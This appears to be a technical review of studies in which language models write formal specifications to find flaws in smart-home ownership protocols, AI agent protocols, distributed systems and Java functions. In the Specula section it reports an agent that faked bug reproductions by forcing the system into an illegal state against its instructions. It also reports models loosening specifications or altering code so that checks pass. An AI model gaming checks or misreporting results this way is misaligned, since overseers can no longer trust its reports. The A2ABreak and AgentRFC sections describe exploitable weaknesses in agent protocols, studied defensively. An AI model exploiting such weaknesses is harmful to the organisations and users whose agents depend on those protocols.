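*Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) presents LL-Verifier, which includes an attacker in its model, unlike RFC2TLA+. For a door lock or a home camera, the attacker may be a former guest or a neighbour. Language models turn an English description of a protocol and a security goal into a state machine and LTL properties, and a model checker searches for a violation. The team applied LL-Verifier to the rules that determine who owns a home device and who may use it.

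Security proofs often assume an attacker who controls the network and can read, block or forge any message. *MASTA* (2026) describes using language models to write this standard attacker model, along with the security requirements, for the Tamarin prover. Fang and colleagues assume instead that the attacker cannot read or disturb other people's traffic, and that the device and the vendor's cloud service work as designed. The attacker has an ordinary account and, in some cases, brief access to the device. The team excludes attackers who reset a device while standing next to it, because some older designs deliberately allow this.

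### A restricted modelling language

The checker is part of Maude, a language for describing systems as rules that rewrite one state into the next. According to Maude's *LTL Model Checking*, the checker works only if the system can reach a finite number of states.

Maude lets users define their own data types and operations, and language models handle this freedom badly. When Fang and colleagues had a language model write Maude directly for three protocols, the code produced runtime errors and covered only 27 of 44 protocol rules. LL-Verifier's language models therefore write in Les, a small language with a 27-line grammar, and a compiler translates Les into Maude.

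| Element of Les | Example |
|---|---|
| principal | a user, a device or the cloud |
| attribute | the cloud's record of who owns a device |
| event | a user asks the cloud to register a device |
| state-transition rule | if the device has no owner and the user presents the right key, the cloud records that user as the owner |
| event rule | a user can present any key that the user knows |

Each state also stores the latest event, so a formula can refer to events as well as lasting conditions. Maude's LTL has no past operators, so a proposition can refer to anything older than the latest event only if an attribute stores it.

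Les marks every rule as either certain or optional. Maude applies a certain rule immediately, as part of the same step. For an optional rule, it explores both runs where the rule takes effect and runs where it does not. By default, users' actions are optional and the reactions of the device and cloud are certain, but declaring a party untrusted makes all its rules optional.

This keeps the search small, and the slowest of 29 models took less than half a second to check. It also means nobody can act between an event and the reactions it is certain to trigger. If a real cloud takes a moment to pass on a change, LL-Verifier will miss a flaw that depends on someone acting in that moment, unless the model makes the reaction optional.

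### Who writes the model and the properties

A person supplies the description of the protocol and the security goal. LL-Verifier then works in five steps:

1. A language model sorts the sentences into four groups: protocol rules, possible events, the starting state, and the attacker and security goals.
2. A person checks that every protocol rule names an event and its result, along with any precondition.
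3. A separate agent (a language model with its own instructions) translates each group into Les. A program collects the names used in the protocol rules and gives them to the agent that writes the event rules, so that both use the same ones.
4. A parser checks the grammar and sends errors back, up to three times. Other repair routines look for known mistakes in the rules' content.
5. The compiler produces the Maude model, and the checker runs.

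Some repairs need no language model. For example, Maude does not allow a rule to produce a variable that its condition never mentions, so a program copies the missing part of the state into the condition. The rule becomes valid but gains a condition that the language model did not write. If the rule describes an attacker's action, the added condition may prevent that action in some states.

The person also does some of the formalising. In the sample input for an iRobot vacuum cleaner, the goal is already worded much like LTL, with "eventually" a point where one thing is true, and "the next time" another is. A user who wrote only "nobody else should be able to take over my vacuum cleaner" would leave the language model much more to decide.

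### From a security goal to a formula

In the vacuum cleaner model, A is the rightful owner and C is the attacker. The proposition *away* (names are shortened here) means that C is not near the device, and *ownerA* means that the cloud lists A as the device's owner. A language model writes a pattern to define each proposition, and the checker compares that pattern with each state.

LL-Verifier's formulas describe the attack instead of the rule. The paper gives this one for an attacker who gains ownership remotely:

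F(away ∧ ownerA ∧ X(away ∧ ¬ownerA))

The checker tests its negation, which is the rule that should hold:

G((away ∧ ownerA) → X(away → ownerA))

While C stays away, A must not lose the device. But the formula does not mention C gaining it. The sample input describes that event instead, which gives F(away ∧ ¬ownerC ∧ X(away ∧ ownerC)). The two formulas detect different changes:

| Change of ownership while C is away | "A loses the device" | "C gains the device" |
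|---|---|---|
| from A to nobody | detected | missed |
| from A to both A and C | missed | detected |
| from A to C | detected | detected |

Some of the flaws that Fang and colleagues found only break the owner's registration, while others add the attacker as a second owner. A thorough check therefore needs both formulas.

Neither formula specifies who caused the change. If A resets the vacuum cleaner while C is away, the first formula classifies this as an attack. LL-Verifier avoids this false alarm by making assumptions about A.

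The paper's other goal, on unauthorised control, uses a formula that describes C switching on a device that C does not own. The formula does not cover switching a device off, and it would also flag a guest who has the owner's permission. For a shared device, somebody has to adjust the formula, the propositions or the starting state.

### Attacker assumptions written in LTL

To set up the vacuum cleaner, A presses a button (*press*), sends a key to the device (*setkey*) and registers with the cloud (*bind*). A can also cancel a registration (*reset*). The propositions *actA* and *actC* stand for any action by A or C. Fang and colleagues write the assumption as five clauses joined by ∧:

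| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(press → X(actC W (setkey ∨ reset))) | after A presses the button, only C acts until A sends a key or resets |
| G(setkey → X(actC W (bind ∨ reset))) | after A sends a key, only C acts until A registers or resets |
| G(reset → X(actC W press)) | after A resets, only C acts until A presses the button again |
| G(ownerA → ¬X actA) | while A is the owner, A does nothing |
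| G(X reset → (bind ∧ ¬ownerA)) | A resets only immediately after a failed registration |

A follows the instructions in order, while C can act any number of times between two of A's actions. The clause that keeps an owner inactive removes the false alarm about A's own reset.

As printed, the last clause prevents A from giving up halfway through the setup and resetting, which the first two clauses appear to allow. It requires *bind* in the step just before a reset, and each state stores only one event. During setup, the event before the reset would be *press*, *setkey* or an action by C, so A can never reset at that point. The search therefore leaves out owners who abandon the setup and start again. This may be harmless, but it is hard to notice when reading the clauses one at a time.

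The paper does not show the assumption and the rule as one formula. They are usually combined as an implication (assumption → rule).

### When an assumption is too strict

The formula is true on every run that breaks the assumption, as with the premise F login on the mail server, so the checker can find an attack only on runs that satisfy the assumption. Suppose an engineer reuses the vacuum cleaner's assumption for a lamp that A shares with a guest. The rule is that the guest loses control of the lamp when A removes them. Removing a guest is an action by the owner, but the assumption is that an owner does nothing, so every run with a removal breaks it. The rule therefore passes even if the removed guest can still control the lamp.

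The engineer might notice that no removal ever happens and add F remove to the assumption. No run then satisfies the assumption, because one clause requires A to act as owner and another forbids it, so every rule passes, including one that is simply *false*.

The vacuity test from the worked example detects this. If the checker still reports a pass when *false* replaces the rule, no run satisfies the assumption. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) describes a similar test for flight software. After each assumption, a tool inserts an assertion that always fails when reached, and warns the user if the program can never reach it.

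This test catches the contradictory assumption but not the lamp's original assumption, which still allows runs without a removal. YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS*, part of the documentation for a hardware checker, describes the same limit. The tool can check that at least one run of a given length obeys the assumptions, but a design that can wait forever in one state will pass this check.

A more specific test for the lamp checks `assumption → G ¬remove`, which should fail with a counterexample in which an owner removes a guest.

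YosysHQ also advises placing assumptions on a design's external inputs rather than its internal signals. For a home device, this means the assumptions should limit what people do without relying on what the cloud records. But two of the five clauses mention *ownerA*, which is the cloud's record.

Fang and colleagues do not describe any test for assumptions that are too strict. Such a test is needed when a property passes, because an overly strict assumption can exclude the runs that would violate the property. The attacks they report do not need the test, since each counterexample is a run that satisfies the assumption.

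### Thirty new flaws

LL-Verifier found 35 flaws in 27 devices. Thirty of them were new and affected 23 vendors. (The text counts only four known flaws in one place, but the benchmark lists five, which fits the total.)

Two kinds of mistake account for 19 of the 30:

- In 11 cases, a key that establishes ownership stayed valid for too long or worked in situations where it should not have.
- In eight cases, the cloud stopped accepting a removed user, but the device itself still obeyed that user's commands.

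The second kind resembles the mail server with the faulty logout. The violated rule is G(command → (¬remove S allow)), where all three propositions refer to the same user. Other flaws arose when a device supported two control systems with separate lists of users, so that removing someone from one list left them on the other. On the iRobot vacuum cleaner, someone who once had access to the device could later cancel the owner's registration from anywhere.

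The team reproduced every new flaw on its own real devices and reported them all to the vendors. Fourteen vendors acknowledged the flaws and are releasing patches. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, which manages the smart-home standard Matter, is also releasing patches.

#### Accuracy without human corrections

Fang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 29 protocols, with descriptions averaging 425 words. This table shows how much LL-Verifier got right:

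| Element | Modelled correctly |
|---|---|
| principals | 98.3% |
| attributes | 99.3% |
| protocol rules | 96.8% |
| properties | 64.3% |

The language models did by far the worst on the properties, even though the sample input nearly spells out the temporal operators. They were much better at describing how a device works than at stating what should never happen to it. Some properties failed because the model left out the definition of a proposition, and others may have failed for reasons the paper does not list.

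Without human corrections, LL-Verifier found the expected flaw in 19 of the 29 protocols. The models that failed needed 2.3 manual corrections on average. All 19 were among the 24 protocols in which the team had discovered new flaws, and none were among the five whose flaws came from earlier papers.

Those five are the best evidence of what LL-Verifier might miss, because earlier papers, all co-written by Xing, had already established the flaws by other means. The five may also have been harder to model, since LL-Verifier got only 89% of their rules right. The sample is small, but it suggests that the number of new flaws does not reliably predict how many a user without the team's experience would find.

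The unaided runs also reported two flaws that did not exist. Fang and colleagues write that any run matching their attack formulas is a confirmed flaw, with no false positives within the defined scope. This claim holds only if the state machine, the assumption and the formula are all correct.

Every protocol in the benchmark has a flaw, so the results do not show how often LL-Verifier would report a flaw in a protocol that has none. The benchmark also counts one flaw per protocol, even for iRobot, where the team reports two.

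### Reproducing a counterexample on a real system

A model checker's counterexample may be impossible on the real device. Trying to reproduce it there tests the description, the state machine and the attacker's assumed abilities together, because a mistake in any of them could make the attempt fail. The 30 new flaws are therefore real in the sense that the devices do behave this way.

That behaviour may still not break a rule the vendor intended. A formula that is too strong can produce a run that happens on the real device but harms nobody. The vendors' replies are better evidence of a broken rule, because a vendor that patches a flaw has accepted that the device should have behaved differently.

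Reproducing the violations that the checker reports cannot show that it found them all. When a property passes, the team has nothing to reproduce, but the checker may have missed a violation because the description left out a feature, the assumption excluded an attack, or the formula was too weak. To estimate how many flaws the checker misses, researchers need protocols with flaws that someone else has found or planted.

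Reproducing a run by hand takes time, but a language model can do some of the work. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn counterexamples for chip designs into tests. Each test starts from a reset and may change only the inputs that the existing test environment controls. The system discards tests that do not compile, so a counterexample without a working test is unconfirmed but not necessarily false.

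### Protocols for AI agents

Agents built on language models have access rules too. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different organisations find one another, log in and hand over tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines A2A, and *AgentRFC* covers five agent protocols, including A2A and MCP.

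| | LL-Verifier | A2ABreak | AgentRFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | Les and Maude, with LTL properties | a state machine, plus Alloy or TLA+ for three findings | TLA+ |
| Who wrote the properties | a language model, from a person's goal | a language model during the search; the researchers for the three formal checks | the researchers |
| What searched for violations | Maude | a language model | the model checker TLC |
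| How the team confirmed them | attacks on real devices | review by three authors, plus the three formal checks | tests on real software, still in progress |

#### A2ABreak

A2ABreak uses language models to extract 929 statements from the A2A standard. Only 283 of them describe states or changes of state. After merging duplicates, A2ABreak has a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. People review the results between stages.

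A language model then searches for missing protections, such as a sensitive transition that needs no permission. The search assumes that everyone, including the attacker, follows the standard and turns on every optional safeguard. Any weakness found this way is in the standard itself, so a correct implementation would have it too. But the method has no LTL formula to check, and no model checker searches all the runs.

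Five runs produced 17 candidates. A language model rejected one of them, and three of the authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Three of the confirmed weaknesses give a good idea of the rest:

- A conversation has no owner, so another client who knows its identifier can join it.
- When agents pass a task along a chain, the identity of the person who started it gets lost.
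- An agent can advertise skills that nobody has verified.

Lotfi and colleagues rechecked these three weaknesses with either Alloy, a language and tool for analysing small models, or TLA+. Each model violated the intended rule with A2A's existing protections and satisfied it after the researchers added their proposed fix. These checks confirm the reasoning but not the behaviour of any running system, and the paper reports no attacks on live agents. The team reported the first two weaknesses to the standard's maintainers and is working with them on a fix.

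The paper reports a precision of 73.3%, or 11 of the 15 distinct candidates that reached the authors. It also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that the system found. Together, these two figures imply a recall of 100%. The reviewers apparently counted only weaknesses that A2ABreak itself had proposed, so the score doesn't account for any it missed.

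LTL would suit some of the other findings. For example, a client may keep receiving updates after losing access, which violates G(update → (¬revoke S grant)). Another finding is that a paused task has no time limit. The corresponding rule, G(paused → F ¬paused), is a liveness property, so an invariant cannot express it. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) provides 30 temporal-logic properties for agent systems, including liveness properties, but leaves deriving models from code to future work.

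#### AgentRFC

AgentRFC defined 11 security principles and turned them into TLA+ invariants. It modeled the five protocols, partly by hand, and TLC found 33 violations.

Some of these violations do not breach a standard. AgentRFC separates rules the protocol requires, rules it only recommends, and rules the researchers added. For instance, A2A sets no limits on what an agent may delegate, so a violation of the delegation principle in A2A is an argument for changing the standard. The paper gives examples of each kind of rule but does not sort the 33 violations by kind.

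Experts can also write an invariant that doesn't match the principle it is meant to express. One principle says that every operation must leave an audit record, and its formula requires at least as many records as messages. This is too weak, because a system that records one message twice and another not at all satisfies it. It is also too strong, because a system that writes each record one step after the message violates it, even though every message gets a record.

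To confirm violations, a program translates the steps of a counterexample into calls to real software. The team ran 42 tests on software for two of the protocols, and some of these tests searched the source code for missing checks. The paper calls its findings preliminary and does not report how many of the 33 violations the tests reproduced. It has a separate label for counterexamples caused by a mistake in the model, which is useful because TLC reports them in the same way as real violations.

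AgentRFC also includes models of two protocols joined by a bridge, a program that passes results from one to the other. Of 21 invariants for these combinations, 20 failed. The standards don't specify how a bridge should behave, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers modelled the bridge. Tests on bridges that people use would show how many of the 20 failures matter.

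## Specifications of distributed systems: SysMoBench and Specula

Fang and colleagues reproduced attacks on real devices, which tests a model only after a property has failed. If the system's code is available, engineers can also record its runs and check whether the model allows them, which makes the result more informative when a property passes too. Two projects combine this check with language models that write TLA+ specifications. The benchmark SysMoBench scores the specifications, and Specula uses them to find bugs. Both cover distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages, and concurrent programs, in which several threads share memory.

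### Replaying recorded runs

Engineers add logging statements to the code to record a run. A program then splits the log into windows, each containing a state, an action and the state that followed. For each window, the model checker TLC tests whether the specification's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, a May 2026 SIGOPS article by the team behind both projects, describes two mistakes Claude Sonnet made when specifying ZooKeeper, a service that helps other systems coordinate. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes in numbered rounds.

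| Event | What ZooKeeper does | What the specification does |
|---|---|---|
| a server that voted for A now votes for B | keeps only the vote for B | keeps both votes |
| a server in round 1 receives a vote from round 2 | moves to round 2, then processes the vote | cannot take the step |

Both mistakes make their windows fail. The first adds states that ZooKeeper never enters, which can cause false alarms. The second removes states that occur in every election, so the checker may miss real faults.

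The test can miss an action that is too permissive, because an action passes if it allows the right next state along with several wrong ones. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, showed this with a spinlock, a lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take until it succeeds. A deliberately loose specification, in which taking the lock could give it to any thread, passed all 28 windows, but it passed only 11 when Dubray required the recorded next state to be the only one possible. That stricter test suits only steps with a single correct outcome, and many steps in concurrent systems have several.

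Replay also cannot check code that did not run. In one of the team's tests, the recorded runs never used one of a lock's actions, so there were no windows for testing that action.

### Eleven systems and four stages

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a benchmark of eleven systems, ranging from a 175-line queue to 5,360 lines of ZooKeeper's election code. Four come from the operating system Asterinas, and seven are distributed. Several use Raft, a protocol in which servers elect a leader to keep their copies of a log identical. A 2026 blog review, also titled *SysMoBench*, notes that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on leader election or consensus, so the scores may not carry over to other kinds of protocol.

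A specification goes through four stages:

| Stage | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| syntax | whether the TLA+ parser accepts the file, with partial credit for individual actions |
| runtime | the share of actions that TLC can execute without an error |
| conformance | the share of logged actions in the code that the specification reproduces |
| invariants | the share of expert-written properties that hold, including some liveness properties |

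The experts write the properties as templates, such as "at most one thread is in the critical section". A second language model fills in the specification's variable names. The language model that writes the specification does not receive the templates, and its prompt forbids it to write invariants. SysMoBench therefore measures how well language models write state machines rather than properties.

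They also get a lot of help. The prompt for the Raft code in Etcd, a widely used data store, lists the actions to include, the features to leave out and rules such as one vote per term. In *Review SysMoBench*, a TLA+ user doubts they could have written such good instructions without first writing the specification.

#### Textbook protocols

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and scored the best of five attempts. All four models reached at least 80% conformance on the spinlock. On Etcd's Raft, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the last two stages with the standard prompt, scoring 7.7% on conformance and 69.2% on invariants. When it translated the code statement by statement instead, it scored 15.4% and 92.3%.

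A specification that leaves out most of a system's behaviour can do well on invariants and badly on conformance, because it also leaves out most ways of breaking a safety property. Liveness properties are harder to satisfy. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 41.9% of them, compared with 8.3% of the safety properties. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to weak temporal reasoning, and many specifications had missing or wrong fairness conditions. Without a fairness condition, a thread may take a lock and then stop forever, which violates the rule that every thread eventually releases its lock.

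The May 2026 article reports results for 11 newer language models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Syntax scores were nearly perfect, but conformance scores averaged about 46% and invariant scores about 41%. Invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest.

SIGOPS blames "textbook modeling", in which a language model describes the published protocol instead of the code. The team first noticed this when Claude's specification of Etcd resembled the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Textbook modeling also caused the vote-counting mistake, since textbook specifications often collect every vote in a set. Ding and colleagues suspected a similar effect when GPT-5.1 missed faults they had planted in internet standards, but they had no recorded runs that could reveal it.

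### Scores since then

Between May and July 2026, Dubray tested the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The models wrote their specifications in JavaScript, which is far more common in training data than TLA+. In the first experiment, on the spinlock, all four passed every stage except conformance, where Opus 4.8 scored 89%, Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 50%, and Haiku 4.5 scored 21%.

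Haiku's specification never left its starting state, so it satisfied all three invariants. It scored 21% on conformance because six of the 28 windows record failed attempts to take the lock, which don't change the state. The format had caused most of the errors. In a simpler format, where the specification is a single function that returns the next state, all four language models scored 100%. Their TLA+ specifications also scored 100% once the prompt fixed the variables and described each step.

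Even in the simpler format, none of the 20 specifications of Etcd's Raft passed every stage. Each language model wrote five, and most mistakes were in the voting rules. Four of Fable 5's specifications matched all 97 windows but broke the invariant that a server's committed entries must exist in its log. Fable 5 had reasoned that a leader never tells a follower to commit an entry the follower lacks. That is true of leaders that follow the protocol, but the checker tried every possible message, including ones that no such leader would send. None of those messages appeared in the recorded runs, so only the invariant could reveal the problem.

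One round of feedback on the failures helped some language models and harmed others. Two of Opus 4.8's five specifications then passed every stage, but three of Sonnet 4.6's fell from at least 93 matching windows to 59 or fewer.

A coding agent, which can explore a repository and run programs, may do better than a single prompt. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five systems from outside the benchmark. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code averaged 100% on syntax, 79% on runtime, 70% on conformance and 84% on invariants. Adding the official TLA+ tools made little difference. Specula scored 100% on every stage, though its developers chose the systems and wrote the invariants for this test. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 seem to be the newest language models with published results of this kind.

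### Writing TLA+ from a description

Without code, a language model has to design the state machine itself, and there are no runs to compare that state machine with. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight language models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Mistral, using comments from 26 published specifications as descriptions and four kinds of prompt. With the best prompt for each measure, 26.6% of the generated specifications parsed and 8.6% passed TLC.

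These averages combine very different language models. Qwen3 30B wrote 23 specifications that parsed, and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 wrote 14 that passed TLC, each with its better prompt. The team also tried GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with one prompt. All 26 of GPT-5's specifications parsed, and seven (26.9%) passed TLC.

The open-weight language models had no TLC passes with three of the four prompts. Bisharat and colleagues attribute at least 97% of those failures to problems with their test setup, such as missing files, so these results are almost no evidence about the prompts.

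A second study from the same group, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, used 100 specifications:

| Language model | Passed TLC | Parsed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 23% |

Many drafts failed because their names did not match those in the original specification's configuration file, which TLC used to run each draft and which the language model had not seen. For example, a draft specification of a clock named its main formula *Spec*, but the file used *HC*. When the prompt supplied the constant and property names, Opus 4.5's rate rose to 26%.

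#### What a TLC pass means here

A pass shows that the draft runs and satisfies the properties named in the configuration file, for the constants given there. The file gives only the names of the properties, and the language model writes their definitions, so it can pass by defining a named property as a trivial formula. In the full dataset, 112 of the 403 configuration files name no property, and a pass with one of those shows only that the draft runs. A pass also does not show that the draft describes the same system as the original.

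The three proprietary language models passed in 30 of 300 attempts. Nine of the passing specifications never left their starting state, and nine more checked only that each variable held the right type of value. That leaves 12 meaningful passes, or 4% of attempts.

Bisharat and colleagues also give a lower figure of 1.7%, but the 4% figure is better. The 1.7% comes from a test that replaces the checked invariants with TRUE, runs TLC again, and counts a pass as meaningful if the new run fails. TRUE holds in every state, so this replacement makes the check easier and cannot by itself cause a failure. A new failure must have another cause, such as the state machine using the same formula to define its starting states. To reveal an empty pass, a test has to make the formula harder to satisfy, as the vacuity test in the worked example does.

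### Properties that restate a definition

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who specialises in TLA+, argued in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that this kind of emptiness is typical. By then, about 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude". Wayne took this as a sign that beginners were now writing specifications with AI, and found that these specifications seldom verified anything.

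Wayne's main example is an Alloy specification from a project in which computers import snapshots of data. A policy says whether unsigned snapshots are acceptable. With shortened names, the access rule is

canImport = allowUnsigned ∨ signed

The specification then asks Alloy to check two properties:

| Property | With the definition of canImport filled in |
|---|---|
| (¬allowUnsigned ∧ ¬signed) → ¬canImport | (¬allowUnsigned ∧ ¬signed) → ¬(allowUnsigned ∨ signed) |
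| signed → canImport | signed → (allowUnsigned ∨ signed) |

In the first row, the two sides of the arrow mean the same thing. In the second row, the right side includes *signed* as one of its options. Both formulas are true for all values of the variables, so no snapshot or policy can violate them. Checking them could at most reveal a mistake in the definition of canImport. The file does not compile, so apparently nobody had run the check.

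A more useful property was within reach. Each snapshot in the specification also has a set of signatures, but nothing connects this set to the value *signed*. One could require that a policy against unsigned data lets in only snapshots that have a signature:

(canImport ∧ ¬allowUnsigned) → (signatures ≠ ∅)

Alloy would find a counterexample in which a snapshot is marked as signed but has no signatures. The original properties rely on the mark being correct, just as G(data → auth) relied on the mail server's own record of the login.

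#### Obvious and subtle properties

An automatic test for trivial formulas would reject both of the project's Alloy properties if it filled in the definition first. It would not reject Wayne's second example, which is in TLA+. There, one action sets *detected* to true and *decision* to "block" in the same step, and the invariant is

G(detected → decision = "block")

The formula can fail, because another action could change the decision later. Wayne still calls such properties "obvious", because they catch only slips such as a missing condition or a forgotten update. Wayne sees the real value of formal methods in subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism or causes several steps apart.

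Wayne gives one counterexample, a specification that the engineer Cheng Huang had AI write. It requires every read to return a version at least as new as any version committed earlier for the same piece of data. Huang was an expert, and the system already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne also gets better properties from language models than most of his clients do, which suggests that the user's skill matters.

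Even with expert help and explicit instructions from Wayne and a client, Claude kept failing to write a good liveness property or action property. An action property restricts how one state may differ from the next (for example, a version number may never decrease). Wayne did not know whether the cause was a lack of training examples or the difficulty of liveness itself, and added that the essay might be "laughably obsolete by June".

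The essay gives a practitioner's impressions and a few examples but no count. In TLA+-Bench, though, 18 of the 30 passes were empty in much the way Wayne describes.

### Specula

Specula, from July 2026, uses coding agents to write a specification of existing code, check the specification with TLC and reproduce any violation on the real system. Cheng and colleagues ran it on 48 open-source systems, by default with Claude Code and Opus 4.8. A run took a median of 3.7 hours and cost about $57.

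#### Where its invariants come from

The agent has to cite evidence for every invariant, and may cite several kinds. About 87% of the invariants cite the code or its comments, 74% cite issue reports and similar discussions, 43% cite earlier fixes or tests, and 20% cite documentation. The sources outside the code matter most, because an invariant taken from the code alone may reflect mistakes in the code.

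They also show where a system deliberately differs from the textbook protocol. Etcd counts a log entry as committed only after it is saved to disk. MongoDB, a database that uses a variant of Raft, can be set to count entries held in memory, which is faster. Checking the usual invariant would flag this as a bug. The agent found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

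Evidence for a rule does not guarantee that the formula expresses it. The comment on the Etcd invariant says that any committed entry is on the disks of a majority of servers. The printed formula says something else, that each server has on its own disk every entry it regards as committed. With three servers, the two come apart in both directions:

| Situation | Comment | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| server 1 has committed entry 5 and stored it; the others have done neither | violated | holds |
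| server 1 has committed entry 5 but not stored it; the others have stored it | holds | violated |

#### Keeping the specification close to the code

The agent adds the logging, records runs and replays them in TLC. If a replay fails, the agent repairs the specification or the logging, and the easiest repair is to make the specification more permissive. For the Raft code in Kudu, another database, one repair to the specification let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The recorded runs then passed, but a delayed message could delete a committed entry.

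TLC caught this because an invariant requires all servers to agree on committed entries. Specula always combines the two checks because replay finds behaviour that the specification wrongly forbids, and the invariants find some of what it wrongly allows. Neither check detects wrongly allowed behaviour that breaks no invariant.

To keep the search manageable, the agent also writes smaller specifications for scenarios such as one where no server crashes. A violation found in one of these also occurs in the full specification, but a passing check covers only that scenario.

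#### Confirmed bugs and false alarms

Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. TLC found 200 of the 249, and the agent noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. The team had reported 89, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The paper does not say whether developers rejected any of the other 21. Four projects account for 46 of the confirmed bugs.

Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, meaning that Specula reproduced on the real code every bug it reported. In the 14 systems they checked with the latest version, it reproduced 136 bugs, two of which had no serious consequences. As with the home devices, confirmation by the developers is stronger evidence than reproduction.

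Of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% were false alarms caused by mistakes in the specification or its invariants. Reproduction removes false alarms only if the language model does it honestly. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this step. The agent correctly rejected 33, but it "reproduced" the other six by forcing the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbid. The team saw no instances of this with Opus 4.8.

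The agent may also revise an invariant if it finds evidence that the invariant is wrong, and it did so for 36 of the 48 systems. One invariant for SONiC, an operating system for network switches, required that a link's two gateways never both be on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant right. The agent could excuse a real fault as an exception in the same way, and the paper does not measure how often that happens.

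### Does Specula answer Wayne?

Specula's results counter the criticism that language models write only properties that cannot fail or that catch only simple mistakes. A property that restates a definition has no counterexamples, but TLC found 200 bugs using Specula's invariants. In the cases where TLC searched for the shortest counterexample, the median length was nine steps. One bug, which was subtle in Wayne's sense, had gone unnoticed in the GCC compiler's parallel programming library since 2021. If a thread woke at the wrong moment, it could go back to sleep with work still waiting, and the program would hang.

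However, the bugs provide no evidence about the invariants that passed. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many invariants passed or how many of those could have failed, so some may be vacuous, like the import rules. Injecting faults into the code would help identify them.

Wayne's point about expertise also still holds. On the five systems used for comparison, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found two bugs on its own and three with the official TLA+ tools, while Specula found 62 with the same language model. One of the three reasons the team gives is Specula's larger number of invariants. Specula comes with about 5,500 lines of instructions from researchers who had spent months specifying systems by hand, so a beginner can now use expertise that people had to supply.

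Specula makes little progress on liveness, which accounts for only 0.9% of its invariants. It relies mostly on TLC's deadlock check, which misses a client that retries forever without getting a reply. It checks temporal formulas directly only on the few specifications small enough to search completely. Specula does better with action properties. One for SONiC requires that, after two switches finish their handshake, a request to synchronise them again must not change the protocol's state. Checking this property exposed a real bug.

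The method also needs a system with code and a development history. A protocol that exists only as a document has no runs to replay and no issue reports or past fixes to show what its designers meant, so its invariants have to come from the text alone.

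## Program specifications that pass the verifier but say too little

Hillel Wayne's criticism of empty properties rested on a few examples, and TLA+-Bench had only about 30 passing specifications to examine. Larger studies cover a simpler kind of specification, which describes what a single function does. These specifications are not LTL formulas, but a verifier can likewise accept one that leaves out most of the intended behavior.

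### One function, two conditions

A precondition must hold when a program calls a function, and a postcondition must hold when the function returns. The verifier tries to prove that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give the example of a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

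| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| precondition | 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z' |
| postcondition | if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z' |

The verifier OpenJML accepts the specification, but the postcondition is too weak because it allows the result 'Q' for 'b' and any result for 'B'. The precondition is too strong because it excludes '+', which the function handles correctly, so the proof does not cover that input.

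### Scoring 14,934 verified specifications

Misu and colleagues collected specifications for 782 Java functions. Most came from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with prompts from three earlier projects. The rest came from Houdini and Daikon, two older tools that use no language model. OpenJML accepted 14,936 specifications, and the team scored all but two of them.

For each function, the team ran the existing code on five inputs to get correct outputs, then changed each output into as many as five wrong ones. Spec-Harness uses these examples to calculate four scores:

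| Score | What it measures | In the letter-swapping example |
|---|---|---|
| post-correctness | share of correct outputs accepted | accepts 'B' for 'b' |
| post-completeness | share of wrong outputs rejected | fails to reject 'Q' for 'b' |
| pre-correctness | share of valid inputs admitted | excludes '+' |
| pre-completeness | share of invalid inputs excluded | not defined, as the function handles every character |

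For each check, Spec-Harness replaces the function's body with a fixed input and output. It then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. A check counts only if one of these proofs succeeds.

Of the verified specifications, 25.7% scored zero on every measure. Most of these (22.7% of all verified specifications) had no postcondition, and more than half of those were the original program with no specification at all. The other zero-scoring specifications came with code that the language model had changed, so OpenJML had verified a different program.

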